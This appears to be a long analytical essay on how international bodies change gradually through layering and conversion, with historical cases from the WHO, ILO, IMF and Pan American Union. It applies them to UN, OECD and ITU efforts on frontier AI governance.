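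Now suppose the eight states are the reformers. They want compulsory inspections and need 32 more votes, but if the 45 are opposed, the eight can get at most seven. They also cannot block other members' proposals without help. They therefore offer $5 million a year for a separate programme that sends inspectors to any state that volunteers, with a steering committee of donors. This is layering, again as Hanrieder would expect.

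But the result depends on the body's financial rules, which her scheme leaves out. If they let the director accept earmarked gifts without a vote, the programme can start at once. If they require two thirds of the members to approve such gifts, any 21 of the 45 can stop it. It helps to read these rules before planning to add a function with outside money.

The example also shows that blocking a proposal takes fewer votes than passing one, since a group of 25 states can block any proposal but cannot pass one. If its members want the definition of a "large dam" to become outdated, they can vote against each update, which requires neither a majority nor money. The result is drift in the usual sense.

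The two schemes give different answers for the same coalitions:

| Coalition seeking change | Mahoney and Thelen, low discretion | Mahoney and Thelen, high discretion | Hanrieder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 states paying 15%, if only votes count as vetoes | Displacement | Conversion | Drift |
| 45 states paying 15%, if withheld money also counts | Layering | Drift | Drift |
| 8 states paying 80% | Layering | Drift | Layering |

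The predictions for the 45 states depend largely on what counts as a veto. Mahoney and Thelen include ways of blocking change from outside the institution, so the row that counts money as a veto is closer to what they meant. In that row, both schemes predict drift if discretion is high, though they define drift differently. If discretion is low, one scheme predicts that the coalition will add something beside the old rules, and the other predicts that it will watch the body decline.

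For the eight, the schemes agree when discretion is low. When discretion is high, Hanrieder still expects layering, which seems more plausible than drift for a coalition that wants a new function. Most of the cases behind the drift cell concern people who wanted a rule to lose its force or who profited while it did. States that want inspections and can pay for them have little reason to wait for circumstances to change.

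### Do the labels explain or only describe?

Béland has argued, alone and again with Powell, that it is often unclear whether concepts such as layering, conversion and drift explain a change or merely describe it. Calling the eight states' inspection programme "layering" describes how it relates to the older rules, but does not explain why the states offered the money that year or why the director accepted. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann's review of studies from 2005 to 2015, identified three recurring criticisms: the concepts are unclear, the account of agents is too static, and the theory has little analytical power.

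The meaning of "layering" is unclear partly because the concept has been successful. *Institutional Layering* (Van der Heijden, 2011) traces the term's use over 60 years and finds that the concept changed incrementally. Two scholars who agree that a body has changed by layering may therefore mean different things.

Some evidence also suggests that the schemes predict poorly. Béland and Powell cite Fenger and colleagues, who found that the 2010 framework hardly counts as a theory if judged by how well it predicts the amount of gradual change. They also introduce Peng's study of immigration policy in Japan. The barriers to formal reform and to reinterpretation were both low, so Hacker's matrix would predict quick revision, but reform was slow. Peng attributes this to a widespread public belief in Japan's ethnic and cultural homogeneity, which conflicted with the government's case for more open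 immigration. Neither matrix includes such beliefs, and Béland and Waddan have criticized Mahoney and Thelen for leaving out ideas.

Defenders of the theory can answer some of these criticisms. The complaint that it merely describes change applies to the four labels, but less to the questions about vetoes and discretion, which an observer can answer before anything has changed. The resulting expectation can then turn out to be wrong, as it did in Japan. Van der Heijden (2010), in *A short history of studying incremental institutional change*, wrote that the book containing the framework gives clearer definitions than Thelen's earlier work and addresses what causes change. Rocco and Thurston proposed their indicators to make the concepts easier to apply consistently.

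*A dynamic theoretical framework of gradual institutional changes*, an article on two Israeli social policies, responds to the criticism that the theory is static. It treats each kind of change as real but limited, and argues that one kind can make another possible by weakening support for an institution or making it less coherent. A body can therefore move from one cell to another. If the voluntary dam inspections continue for ten years, the body will have inspectors, manuals and precedents, and its staff will have more rules to interpret than at the start.

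Mahoney and Thelen write that only concrete cases can show whether their arguments hold, and Hanrieder calls her concepts thinking tools that still need refinement, not finished hypotheses. These fairly modest claims are a fair defence against the charge of failed prediction, but they also mean that a cell in either table is not evidence that a particular body will change.

### How defenders keep rules in place

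In *When do institutions “bite”?*, Capoccia makes a different criticism. He argues that theories of gradual change focus on reformers and treat institutions as too easy to change, without explaining when rules constrain the people who want to change them. He also notes that discretion is hard to measure unless a rule sets an exact number, and he suggests two features that help existing rules survive.

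One is the consistent use of the same categories across connected rules. Since 1949, West Germany and then reunified Germany have distinguished legitimate politics from activities that threaten the democratic order. The distinction appears in rules on parties, associations, free assembly and public employment. Its application has changed little despite heated controversies, partly because judges and officials risk their reputations if they depart from an established understanding. This consistency is easier to measure than discretion. Lieberman and Singh, whom Capoccia cites, checked nine policy areas for ethnic categories and gave one point for each area that used them.

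A similar count would be useful before anyone attempts conversion. If the dam body's treaty, staff rules, budget and guidance all describe reports as voluntary, a director who starts to treat the reports as the basis for an audit will face more resistance than one would expect from the treaty article alone.

The other feature is control over the timing of reform. Public interest usually fades, so those in charge can appear to give way, delay the decision, and shelve the reform once attention has moved on. Capoccia takes an example from Culpepper's research on corporate governance. When scandals over executive pay broke out in France in the 2000s, the government repeatedly left the response to industry committees and self-regulation, and companies avoided substantial compulsory limits.

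The same tactic could defeat the coalition of 45. Suppose a dam collapses and all 45 states demand reviews, but the chair refers the proposal to an expert committee for two years. By the time it returns, six of the governments have lost interest and abstain. The proposal gets 39 votes and fails, although its opponents never had the 21 votes needed to block it.

Slow change gives such defenders many opportunities to resist. In *Continuity Agents, Institutionally-Embedded Political Conflicts, and the Contingent Evolvement of Gradual Change* (2016), Mandelkern and Koreh studied two welfare reforms that Israel's finance ministry and its allies introduced step by step. They call the opponents "continuity agents" and argue that the outcome depended on how well each side used existing rules and found allies. *Interrupting gradual institutional change* (2018) reports that opponents reversed a welfare-to-work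 reform and stalled the privatization of housing for people with intellectual disabilities. Gradual reforms are vulnerable because they take a long time, depend on many successive steps, and leave the old institutions in place as a base for resistance. A programme that depends on yearly donations is vulnerable for the same three reasons.

Mahoney and Thelen write that those who benefit from an institution have to keep mobilizing support for it, and that stability is never automatic. But their scheme reduces all this effort to a strong or weak veto. Capoccia wants to extend the theory rather than abandon it, and Mandelkern and Koreh also present their work as an expansion. Their findings add two questions to any diagnosis: who sets the timetable, and what could opponents do after the first step has succeeded?

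### What the schemes are useful for

The schemes can help rule out a proposed route by showing that it lacks something it needs, provided that the user applies them to a specific function and not to the body as a whole. They cannot be used to predict whether a body will change, when, or by how much.

The dam body's secretariat may already ask members to clarify their reports. The rule leaves it a good deal of discretion over what to ask, so conversion might provide better information. Conversion would not provide a right of inspection, because the rule does not mention entering a dam.

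The adviser would have to look to the other routes for inspection. A treaty amendment would need ratification. A voluntary programme would need a donor, a director allowed to accept the money, and states willing to let inspectors in. If the states with the most dangerous dams do not volunteer, the programme could run for years without visiting any of those dams. Neither classification scheme covers this problem, because both classify how rules change, not whom the new rules reach.

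## Layering: adding new functions beside an old mandate

Most of what international bodies now do about AI began as an addition to an older mandate, such as a new programme, fund, declaration or committee. Some additions need much more agreement than others, and those that need little usually can't require much of members afterwards.

### Instruments and the consent they require

| Instrument | Who has to agree | What it can oblige members to do | What it cannot do |
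|---|---|---|---|
| Work programme | The staff, and the members who approve the plan and budget | Nothing new | Make a member answer questions or cooperate |
| Specially funded unit | A donor, and whoever may accept the money | Nothing, unless they want its grants or services | Reach a state that wants nothing from it |
| Declaration with a review procedure | A majority or consensus of members | In law, usually nothing; politically, to explain themselves | Penalize silence |
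| Subsidiary organ | The majority that the body's rules require | Pay a share of its costs, if the regular budget covers them | Use powers over members that the treaty does not grant |
| Optional protocol | Each state that joins, by ratification | Whatever the protocol contains, even inspection | Bind states that stay out |

The order is approximate. A declaration that needs consensus can be harder to obtain than a committee that needs a simple majority.

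A work programme mainly binds an organisation's staff. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has worked on practical uses of AI since 2017, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Its highest conference did not adopt a resolution on the subject until 2022. Governments that saw no use in the work could ignore it.

When a donor funds a special unit within an international body, the donor chooses the work and the body provides its name, premises and staff rules. The unit can attach conditions to its grants, so a state that wants one may agree to share data in return. The largest AI companies don't need grants, but some might value a good test result from a neutral laboratory.

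Members can vote for a declaration without accepting any legal duty. The declaration's review procedure relies on embarrassment, since governments that send no report are named on a public list. But if the body's treaty already allows it to demand reports, the declaration can make use of that power.

The only real obligation a subsidiary organ can impose on members is to pay for it. When the UN General Assembly created a peacekeeping force for Suez in 1956, it divided the cost among all members. France and the Soviet Union later refused to pay for peacekeeping, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that such costs were expenses of the organization, which members must share. Both countries still did not pay, so even this obligation depends on how much a large member minds breaching it.

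An optional protocol is a separate treaty attached to an older one. Only the states that want it need to ratify it, so a state that dislikes it cannot stop it from applying to the others. Some protocols have led to inspections. But a frontier AI protocol without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading developers.

### A WHO programme that lived on donations

Each member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote, and in the organization's early years this made family planning almost impossible to discuss. In 1952 Norway proposed an expert committee on population and health, but the proposal failed after several Catholic countries objected. According to Hanrieder, supporters eventually got round the opposition of the Vatican and Catholic member states. By the 1960s they were working to create a "special" programme for human reproduction, to be funded by voluntary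 donations.

WHO's regular budget comes from contributions that every member owes, so an opponent could complain of being made to pay for any research on contraception that it funded. Donations, such as Sweden's, avoided this objection. They also left the programme fairly independent of WHO's central decision-making and operating procedures, so opponents had fewer chances to vote on what it did.

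The programme started in 1972 and focused on research and on training researchers in developing countries. The UN's development and population agencies and the World Bank became co-sponsors in 1988, and the programme still exists. It added a function that some members opposed, about as successfully as its supporters could have hoped.

The WHO programme had an advantage that a programme for overseeing AI would lack. A government that opposed contraception could ignore it, and the countries that wanted its help lost nothing. Absences would do more harm to a programme that tests frontier models, because it could miss the most dangerous ones, just as the invented dam inspections could miss the most dangerous dams. Donors could still copy part of the arrangement by giving a host body (an existing international body proposed as the home of a new function) enough voluntary money to hire evaluators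 and buy computing power within months, without asking the members that object. The host body would depend on the developers for access to the models.

### The ILO Declaration of 1998

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, works mainly through conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them. By the late 1990s the ILO had about 180 conventions, but many states had ratified only a few. Hanrieder treats the ILO's Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work as a response to this gap.

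The ILO's annual conference adopted the Declaration in June 1998, with no votes against and 43 abstentions. It covers four subjects: freedom of association and collective bargaining, forced labour, child labour, and discrimination at work. Under the Declaration, every member has an obligation to respect the principles on these subjects because it belongs to the ILO, whether or not it has ratified the conventions behind them. The obligation therefore applied to the United States and China, neither of which had by then ratified the two main conventions on trade unions.

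The Declaration also had its own review procedure. Each year the ILO asked states that had not ratified a core convention to report on their law and practice in that field, and a group of experts reviewed the replies. The ILO also published a yearly global report on one of the four subjects and used it to decide where to offer technical help. The procedure was explicitly promotional, and it added no penalties and no way to bring a complaint.

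A declaration cannot normally create a duty to report, but the new procedure relied on a duty that already existed. The ILO's constitution lets its governing body request reports on conventions that a member has not ratified, and members had accepted that article when they joined. The Declaration was therefore layering with some conversion, since an old power to request reports gained a more focused use. Anyone planning a similar layer for AI should check the host body's treaty for little-used reporting powers before drafting anything new.

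Ratifications of the core conventions rose a great deal in the following years. It is hard to say how much of this the Declaration caused, because the ILO had already begun a ratification campaign in 1995. Ratifying a convention also does not mean complying with it. Some lawyers thought the Declaration did harm. Philip Alston argued in 2004 that it favoured a few broad principles over detailed and enforceable rights. Hanrieder, drawing on work by the lawyer Laurence Helfer, argues more neutrally that the Declaration's monitoring now interacts with the older labour law and has changed what the organization as a whole produces. If that is right, the layer added by the Declaration did affect the ILO's core work.

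An equivalent for AI would have each government report on how it supervises the frontier developers in its territory. On the ladder of functions this would be self-reporting, but by states instead of companies, and it could cover governments that would never ratify an AI treaty. The reports might well lack detail, but each government would have to either state in writing that it has no way of learning about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models or claim that it has one, and others could check that claim against the next incident.

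### How the Commercial Bureau became the Pan American Union

Both of these layers were responses to obstruction, by opponents who could vote in one case and by states that would not ratify in the other. The process was different in the Americas, where a diplomatic conference in Washington created the Commercial Bureau of the American Republics in 1890, almost as an afterthought. By 1910 the Bureau had become the Pan American Union. Long and Schulz (2022), in *Compensatory Layering and the Birth of the Multipurpose Multilateral IGO*, regard the Union as the first intergovernmental organization to deal with many subjects under inclusive rules on membership and decisions. That distinction usually goes to the League of Nations, which came a decade later.

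The Bureau's original job was to collect and distribute commercial information. Its founders modeled it on the single-purpose unions that European states had set up for matters such as telegraphs and post. Like most of those unions, it operated under one government, and the US State Department ran it. Latin American governments accepted the Bureau as the place for cooperation in the hemisphere but objected to how much control the United States had.

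The United States compromised by offering to widen the Bureau's mandate and revising its decision-making procedures to partly meet the Latin Americans' demands. A conference in Mexico City in 1901–02, for example, put the Bureau under a board of the members' diplomats in Washington, chaired by the US Secretary of State. Each compromise changed what the members argued about next, and after twenty years the Bureau had a range of functions that nobody had planned in 1890.

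Long and Schulz call this process compensatory layering. Weaker states tolerate a stronger state's control in return for a wider mandate and somewhat more say. In Hanrieder's account, by contrast, rich states add layers because they cannot win votes. The Union also does not fit two common explanations of why such organizations exist, that great powers design them in settlements after major wars and that practical needs dictate their form.

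Long and Schulz expect compensatory layering only where three conditions hold. First, the organization must be focal, meaning its members see it as the natural place to cooperate and have few alternatives. Second, power among the members must be very unequal, so that the weaker ones are unhappy with who is in control but unable to build a good substitute, while the strong state has the resources to make concessions. Third, the members must want different designs, since otherwise they would have nothing to trade. Long and Schulz developed the concept to explain a single case, so for other organizations these conditions are a prediction that still needs testing.

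Two of the conditions fit AI well. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and governments disagree about what an international body should do. But AI has no focal organization. A government dissatisfied with the United Nations can take its AI policy to the G7, the OECD or the next summit, and so can a great power when other members press it for concessions.

If one forum did become focal, the history of the Bureau suggests that weaker states might win more subjects on the agenda, training, help with computing power and seats on a governing board. These gains would be most useful to countries with no AI industry. But the bargains of 1890 to 1910 were about what the Bureau did and who ran it. Oversight would require the stronger states to open their own companies to examination, and nothing in this case shows that compensatory layering can achieve that.

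### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The newest layers on AI at the United Nations are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established by Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. An advisory board set up by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had recommended the panel a year earlier, according to the news site Common Dreams. Guterres wanted governments to base policy on facts they could trust and share rather than guesswork or hype.

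The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. The Republic, an American newspaper, reports that two are American and two Chinese, the most the resolution allows for any nationality. Most are AI experts, but the panel also includes the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments, and Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

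The panel summarizes existing research on non-military AI in a yearly report, which must not prescribe policies. It first met on 3 March 2026, by video. The ITU, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the UN's technology office share the work of its secretariat. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the UN system's existing capacities, which kept costs low but made the panel dependent on staff whose employers have other work for them.

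The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first one in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, where the panel was due to present its first report. The organizers held it alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. That summit and a parallel forum on the information society drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). This attendance shows wide interest, but participants did not have to commit to anything.

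The Dialogue is on the ladder's convening rung, and the panel is on the rung for shared scientific assessment. Neither has a right to see unreleased models, confidential test results or company logs. The panel could still help people who want oversight. For instance, it might report that it cannot estimate how often AI agents misbehave inside companies because only the companies have the records. A government that wanted to make disclosure compulsory could then cite that finding from forty experts around the world.

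The United Nations has had its own reason to want more than the panel and the Dialogue provide. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting. Nothing in the mandates of the panel or the Dialogue would have required OpenAI to notify the agency.

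### The G7 reporting framework at the OECD

The G7, an informal group of seven large democracies, went slightly further. In October 2023 its leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 has no permanent staff, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organization of 38 mostly rich countries, built and runs a reporting framework for the code. The framework opened in February 2025.

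Each participating developer fills in a long questionnaire on topics including how it identifies and manages risks, protects its models from theft, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers from any country can take part, but the first round included no Chinese organizations, and Meta did not participate.

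This is the only one of these three AI layers in which companies themselves report to an international body in a common format. Readers can compare two developers' answers to the same question and see which is vague. The OECD does not audit the answers, and it cannot require a developer to answer or to correct a misleading reply.

Publication also limits what developers will write. Because everyone can read the answers, the OECD learns little that the public does not, and developers have good reason to leave out an unfixed weakness or an embarrassing test result. A confidential annex could help, and developers could agree to one without any change to the OECD's treaty. But they would need to trust the OECD with secrets, and governments would have to decide which of them could read the annex.

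### The ITU and its resolution on AI

The ITU is much older and has a wider membership, with 194 member states. It rests on two treaties, a Constitution and a Convention. Every four years its members hold a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the budget, elects the leadership and revises the resolutions that guide the staff. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that Article 1 of the Constitution defines the ITU's scope, which was originally international telecommunications. Since the 1998 conference, the ITU has nonetheless expanded into information technology and studies of the internet. How far it should expand is still disputed, and the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, is among those who want it to stay within its technical remit.

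AI entered the ITU's work by the same route. Members proposed a resolution on it in 2018 (*Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018) but did not adopt one until 2022, in Bucharest. Canada and the United States submitted one draft in *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and European governments submitted another.

The result was Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which limits the ITU to acting "within its mandate and core competencies". The ITU should study how AI can make telecommunications more efficient, and help build the networks on which AI runs. The resolution instructs the Secretary-General to report on this work every year. It invites members to share experience, but does not require them to do anything about the AI systems that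 their companies build.

The ITU does a great deal of AI work within those limits. An internal review in 2025 found more than 100 AI activities, and by March 2026 the ITU had published or was developing over 470 AI standards and related documents. Many concern the use of AI in mobile networks, video or broadcasting. Some are closer to the risks of frontier models, such as work on security threats from AI agents and on ways to establish an agent's identity. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law. The Secretary-General's report to the members also mentions a request for more AI funding.

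Two further proposals, made at other meetings, were limited to telecommunications. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), from Australia, Canada and the United States, proposed a resolution on AI "in support of" telecommunications. The APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, an Asia-Pacific draft with a Chinese lead contact, had the more ambitious aim of ensuring that AI in telecommunications is safe and trustworthy.

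#### The proposals for Doha

The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November 2026. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no change to the Constitution or the Convention, and argued that members could alter the ITU's policies and direction more efficiently by more dynamic means. This is close to the reason states use layering, although here the United States wanted to use a resolution to narrow the ITU's work.

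The United States submitted one of six proposals for Resolution 214. According to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID commentary by the telecommunications specialist Anthony Rutkowski, it wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The other proposals came from the African states, the Arab states, the European telecommunications conference CEPT, Australia, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski, who opposed the American text, described the other five as modest.

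One participant, HILL, had asked for far more. In October 2025 its *Call for AI Red Lines* urged an ITU expert group to support binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. Such provisions would naturally belong in the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that ITU members last revised in 2012. That revision is a poor precedent. Many countries, including the United States, did not sign or ratify it because they thought it reached too far into internet governance, as the American advocacy group Public Knowledge explains. Some members wanted to reopen the regulations in Doha, and others wanted to end the review.

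#### What Doha decided

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 member states attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its collected decisions. The ITU's announced priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise for developing countries. Arete News describes the outcome as an agreement to expand the ITU's work on AI. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, writes that the decisions determine the organization's work programmes.

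The announced priorities are standards and training, which the ITU was already doing, and they do not show what happened to the American prohibition. CircleID notes that only authorized ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, which the ITU posted on 27 November. Until the revised Resolution 214 is public, no published text supports a claim that Doha either gave the ITU a role in governing AI or ruled one out.

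For now, the ITU's role in AI is limited to convening discussions and setting voluntary standards. It has nearly universal membership, an established budget and engineers who know how to write standards, which are good reasons to give it a supporting role. Its AI work gives it no information about frontier models beyond what their developers have published.

### Where layers go wrong

A layer that depends on a few donors can lose its money, or its independence, when a donor's interests change. A large contributor can have great influence even over the core of a body, as it did at WHO. Hanrieder recounts that after the World Health Assembly endorsed a model list of essential medicines in the late 1970s, the United States withheld contributions and forced WHO to accept zero real growth in its regular budget. Donors increasingly took their health projects to the World Bank and, later, to public-private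 partnerships.

A further problem for AI is that some of the richest potential donors are the companies to be overseen. The ITU plans to train teachers and set up AI clubs in schools in five African countries with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and another foundation. This is a reasonable way to pay for school clubs, but an evaluation unit funded the same way would be testing its donor's products. The unit could reduce this conflict of interest by charging every developer a fee under a fixed formula, or by taking money only from governments and for several years at a time.

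Other layers keep their funding but never affect the body's core. Their staff hold workshops and publish reports while members' obligations stay the same. The ILO's Declaration avoided this because its reviews fed into the organization's older work on conventions and technical help. A comparable sign for the OECD framework would be a government refusing to buy AI models from developers that have not reported, or a regulator treating a false answer as an offence. Hanrieder also points to the opposite danger, that the additions gradually replace the core or make it irrelevant. That would matter less for AI because the existing bodies have no core powers over developers to lose.

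The work of international bodies on AI already overlaps considerably. The ITU counted 406 AI projects across the UN system in 2024 and 729 in 2025, and the working group that coordinates them covers more than 60 UN entities. Resolution 214 lists UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of two standards organizations among the bodies working on AI. According to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), the information society forum met in Geneva during the week of the first Global Dialogue, with the ITU, UNESCO, UNCTAD and the UN Development Programme as coordinators. A small country with two diplomats in the city could not follow it all. Developers can take part in whichever scheme requires the least of them and point to it when another body asks for more.

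Trade negotiators dealt with a similar problem in 1994, when they created the World Trade Organization. They insisted on a "single undertaking", which required states to accept the whole package of agreements. Hanrieder cites this as a deliberate way to prevent layering. It worked because states wanted access to one another's markets, and no AI body yet offers anything comparable.

One advantage of overlap is that work can continue in one forum when members block it in another. This advantage is smaller if the forums share staff. The ITU helps run the secretariat of the UN scientific panel, so a ban on ITU work that supports AI governance could raise doubts about whether ITU staff may keep working for the panel.

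Finally, members may accept a new function because it will never constrain them. The United States helped to write Resolution 214 in 2022 and co-sponsored the proposal on AI standards in 2024, both of which limited the ITU to telecommunications. In 2026 it tried to prohibit any work that supported regulation. A change of government in Washington may explain much of this, but the sequence is consistent with states tolerating a layer for as long as it is harmless to them.

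Easy approval is not a reason to dismiss an added function, because one that starts out harmless can still grow, as the Commercial Bureau did. Strong opposition does not prove that an addition has real powers, since the United States voted against the appointment of a scientific panel that cannot require companies to hand over documents.

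## Conversion: putting existing powers to a new use

In conversion, people who already hold a power begin to use it for a new purpose. Opponents therefore have no text to vote against, as they would if a new programme, declaration or committee were proposed.

The technical advice that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives to governments began through conversion. The drafters of the IMF's treaty, the Articles of Agreement, met at Bretton Woods in 1944. They wanted an organization that would oversee exchange rates and lend to members short of foreign currency, and they did not plan a separate advisory service. But in December 1946, before the IMF had made a single loan, Ecuador asked for help with banking reform, and the IMF agreed. Boughton (2024), in *Interpreting and Amending the IMF Mandate, 1944–2011*, treats such advice as implicit in the broad purposes in Article I, such as promoting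 exchange stability. Requests grew until, in 1964, the IMF set up three units to handle them, but members did not write the activity into the treaty until 1978.

A conversion usually starts with a clause broad or ambiguous enough to allow more than one reading, and somebody entitled to apply it, here the IMF's management and staff. The other members tolerate the first use, often because they lose nothing by it, and the body repeats it until it seems normal. It is easiest to object at the first use. In the IMF's case, an objector twenty years later would have had to take a free service away from governments that relied on it.

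Unlike layering, conversion adds no new rule, programme or organ. The IMF's three units of 1964 were therefore layers, built on a power the staff had already converted. The two are harder to tell apart when a governing board records its new reading of an old clause in a formal decision. The decision is still conversion if it only explains what the board thinks the clause already allows, but it is a new rule, and so layering, if it gives members a new duty.

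Conversion, unlike drift, requires somebody to act on purpose. If everyone inside the body kept to their old routines for five years, drift would continue, because it comes from changes outside the body, but conversion would stop.

### How far a body may reinterpret its mandate

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has dealt with the limits of reinterpretation in several advisory opinions, which are not binding but which lawyers give great weight.

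In 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem assassinated Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The Charter did not mention compensation claims, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one against a state responsible for such a death. The Court said that it could, in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It reasoned that the UN must have the powers essential to its duties, even if the Charter does not state them (lawyers call these "implied powers"). If the UN could not bring claims, its agents would have to depend on their own governments for protection.

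Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented in part, favored a narrower rule under which a power could be implied only from one the Charter expressly grants, not from the organization's general purposes. The disagreement still matters because almost any activity can be connected to a purpose as broad as peace or health.

The UN Charter provides for military enforcement by the Security Council but does not mention peacekeeping. In its opinion in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice nevertheless accepted, by nine votes to five, that peacekeeping costs were the UN's own expenses. The judges held that UN action appropriate for one of the organization's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers. They added that each UN organ must, at least at first, judge the extent of its own powers.

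This presumption helps whoever acts first, because objectors must show that the action was unlawful. However, Judge Percy Spender, who agreed with the result, warned that a majority cannot enlarge the Charter merely by repeating a practice, especially when a minority of members opposes it.

The International Court of Justice found a limit to conversion in 1996, when it declined by 11 votes to 3 to answer a question from the WHO. The WHO had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for a request from a specialized agency such as the WHO: the agency must have authority to request opinions, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities.

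The WHO failed only the last condition. The Court accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, for example by preparing for casualties. But those effects are the same whether using the weapons is lawful or not, so the WHO did not need an answer about legality to do its work. The judges also relied on the "principle of speciality", under which states give each organization limited powers for particular tasks. Within the UN system, questions about force and weapons belong to the UN itself. On the same day, the Court answered a very similar question from the General Assembly.

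*Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* recounts that some governments had argued for an even stricter limit, under which bodies such as the WHO could carry out only the tasks expressly listed in their treaties, with whatever implied powers were absolutely necessary for those tasks. The Court found that the power at issue did not follow from the WHO's constitution, but it did not reject implied powers for agencies.

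### Does an existing mandate already cover frontier AI?

A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, separates proposals to apply existing international institutions to AI from proposals to adapt them. Supporters of applying them hold that international law already covers AI adequately, while supporters of adapting them concede that it does not yet do so clearly. Anyone who says that an agency's mandate "already covers" frontier AI is making the first claim. A lawyer could test that claim with five questions based on the Court's opinions and the IMF's experience.

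1. Which clause is the claim based on, and does that clause grant a power or only state a purpose?
2. Is the new activity necessary for a task that members gave the agency, or merely related to one?
3. Does the subject belong to another body in the same system?
4. Have members accepted similar uses of the clause, and did a substantial minority object?
5. Would the new reading allow only the agency to act, or would it also oblige members to do something?

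The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office distinguishes an organization's mandate (the objectives it must pursue) from its jurisdiction (its legal authority to assess and enforce members' compliance with their obligations). An agency can have a mandate to work on a subject without any jurisdiction over it.

The WHO's constitution gives it the task of advancing work against epidemic disease. If an AI model could help people make dangerous pathogens, the WHO could therefore almost certainly study how the model affects the risk of outbreaks and advise health ministries. It could probably also test the model if the developer offered access. But if it tried to decide whether the developer may release the model, it would face much the same objection as in 1996, because an outbreak makes people equally ill whether or not the release was lawful.

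Supporters could reply that preventing outbreaks is the WHO's job and that testing before release is prevention. This is a reasonable argument for studying and testing, but a much weaker one for licensing or inspection, which would place new duties on states and companies. Legally, the WHO probably has a mandate to work on the subject but no jurisdiction over developers.

Few such disputes reach the Court, because only certain UN organs and agencies may request an opinion. An informal forum such as the G7 has no founding treaty to limit its powers. The limit on conversion is therefore usually what the members will accept.

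### How the IMF came to review its members' economies

The IMF's treaty originally required each member to keep its currency at a fixed rate, or "par value", which it could change only under agreed rules. The system was based on the US dollar, which other governments could exchange for gold. Article XIV allowed members to keep certain restrictions on currency payments for a time. Members that still had restrictions after five years had to consult the IMF about keeping them, and these consultations began in 1952.

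By 1958 most advanced economies had lifted most of the restrictions, so the IMF would soon have no right to consult them. In November 1959 its legal department advised that the Articles did not require such countries to hold regular consultations, but allowed the IMF to consult any member on matters within its purposes. The IMF's Executive Board discussed the issue for several months, and much of the debate concerned national sovereignty.

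In 1960 the Board decided that these consultations were not mandatory, but said there was "great merit in periodic discussions", which would ordinarily take place about once a year. The United Kingdom went first in 1961, and every other member in the same position agreed to take part. Many governments wanted an independent assessment of their policies, and the voluntary consultations usually ended without a formal finding by the Board. An obligation to discuss currency restrictions had led to a regular review of each country's general economic situation, without any change in the treaty.

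#### The end of fixed exchange rates

In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. The largest industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates that December, but the system collapsed for good in March 1973. The IMF had lost much of its original job, but its treaty still required par values, so governments that let their currencies float were breaching it.

Between 1972 and 1974, a committee of 20 IMF governors tried and failed to restore a system of fixed but adjustable exchange rates. Its final report gave the IMF responsibility for "surveillance" of how countries adjusted, the first time anyone had listed this as a separate task from consultation. France still wanted a return to fixed rates as a long-term goal, and the United States refused. Officials from the two countries, Jacques de Larosière and Edwin Yeo, settled the matter in secret talks. France accepted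 a "stable system of exchange rates" in place of a "system of stable exchange rates". In return, the United States agreed that the IMF would exercise "firm surveillance" over members' exchange rate policies.

Ministers endorsed the agreement in Jamaica in January 1976, the IMF's governors approved the amendment that April, and it entered into force in April 1978 after a long ratification. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2016) describes part of this Second Amendment as turning policies the IMF had adopted over the years into law. The amendment gave technical advice an explicit legal basis 31 years after Ecuador's request and legalized the floating rates that many members already had.

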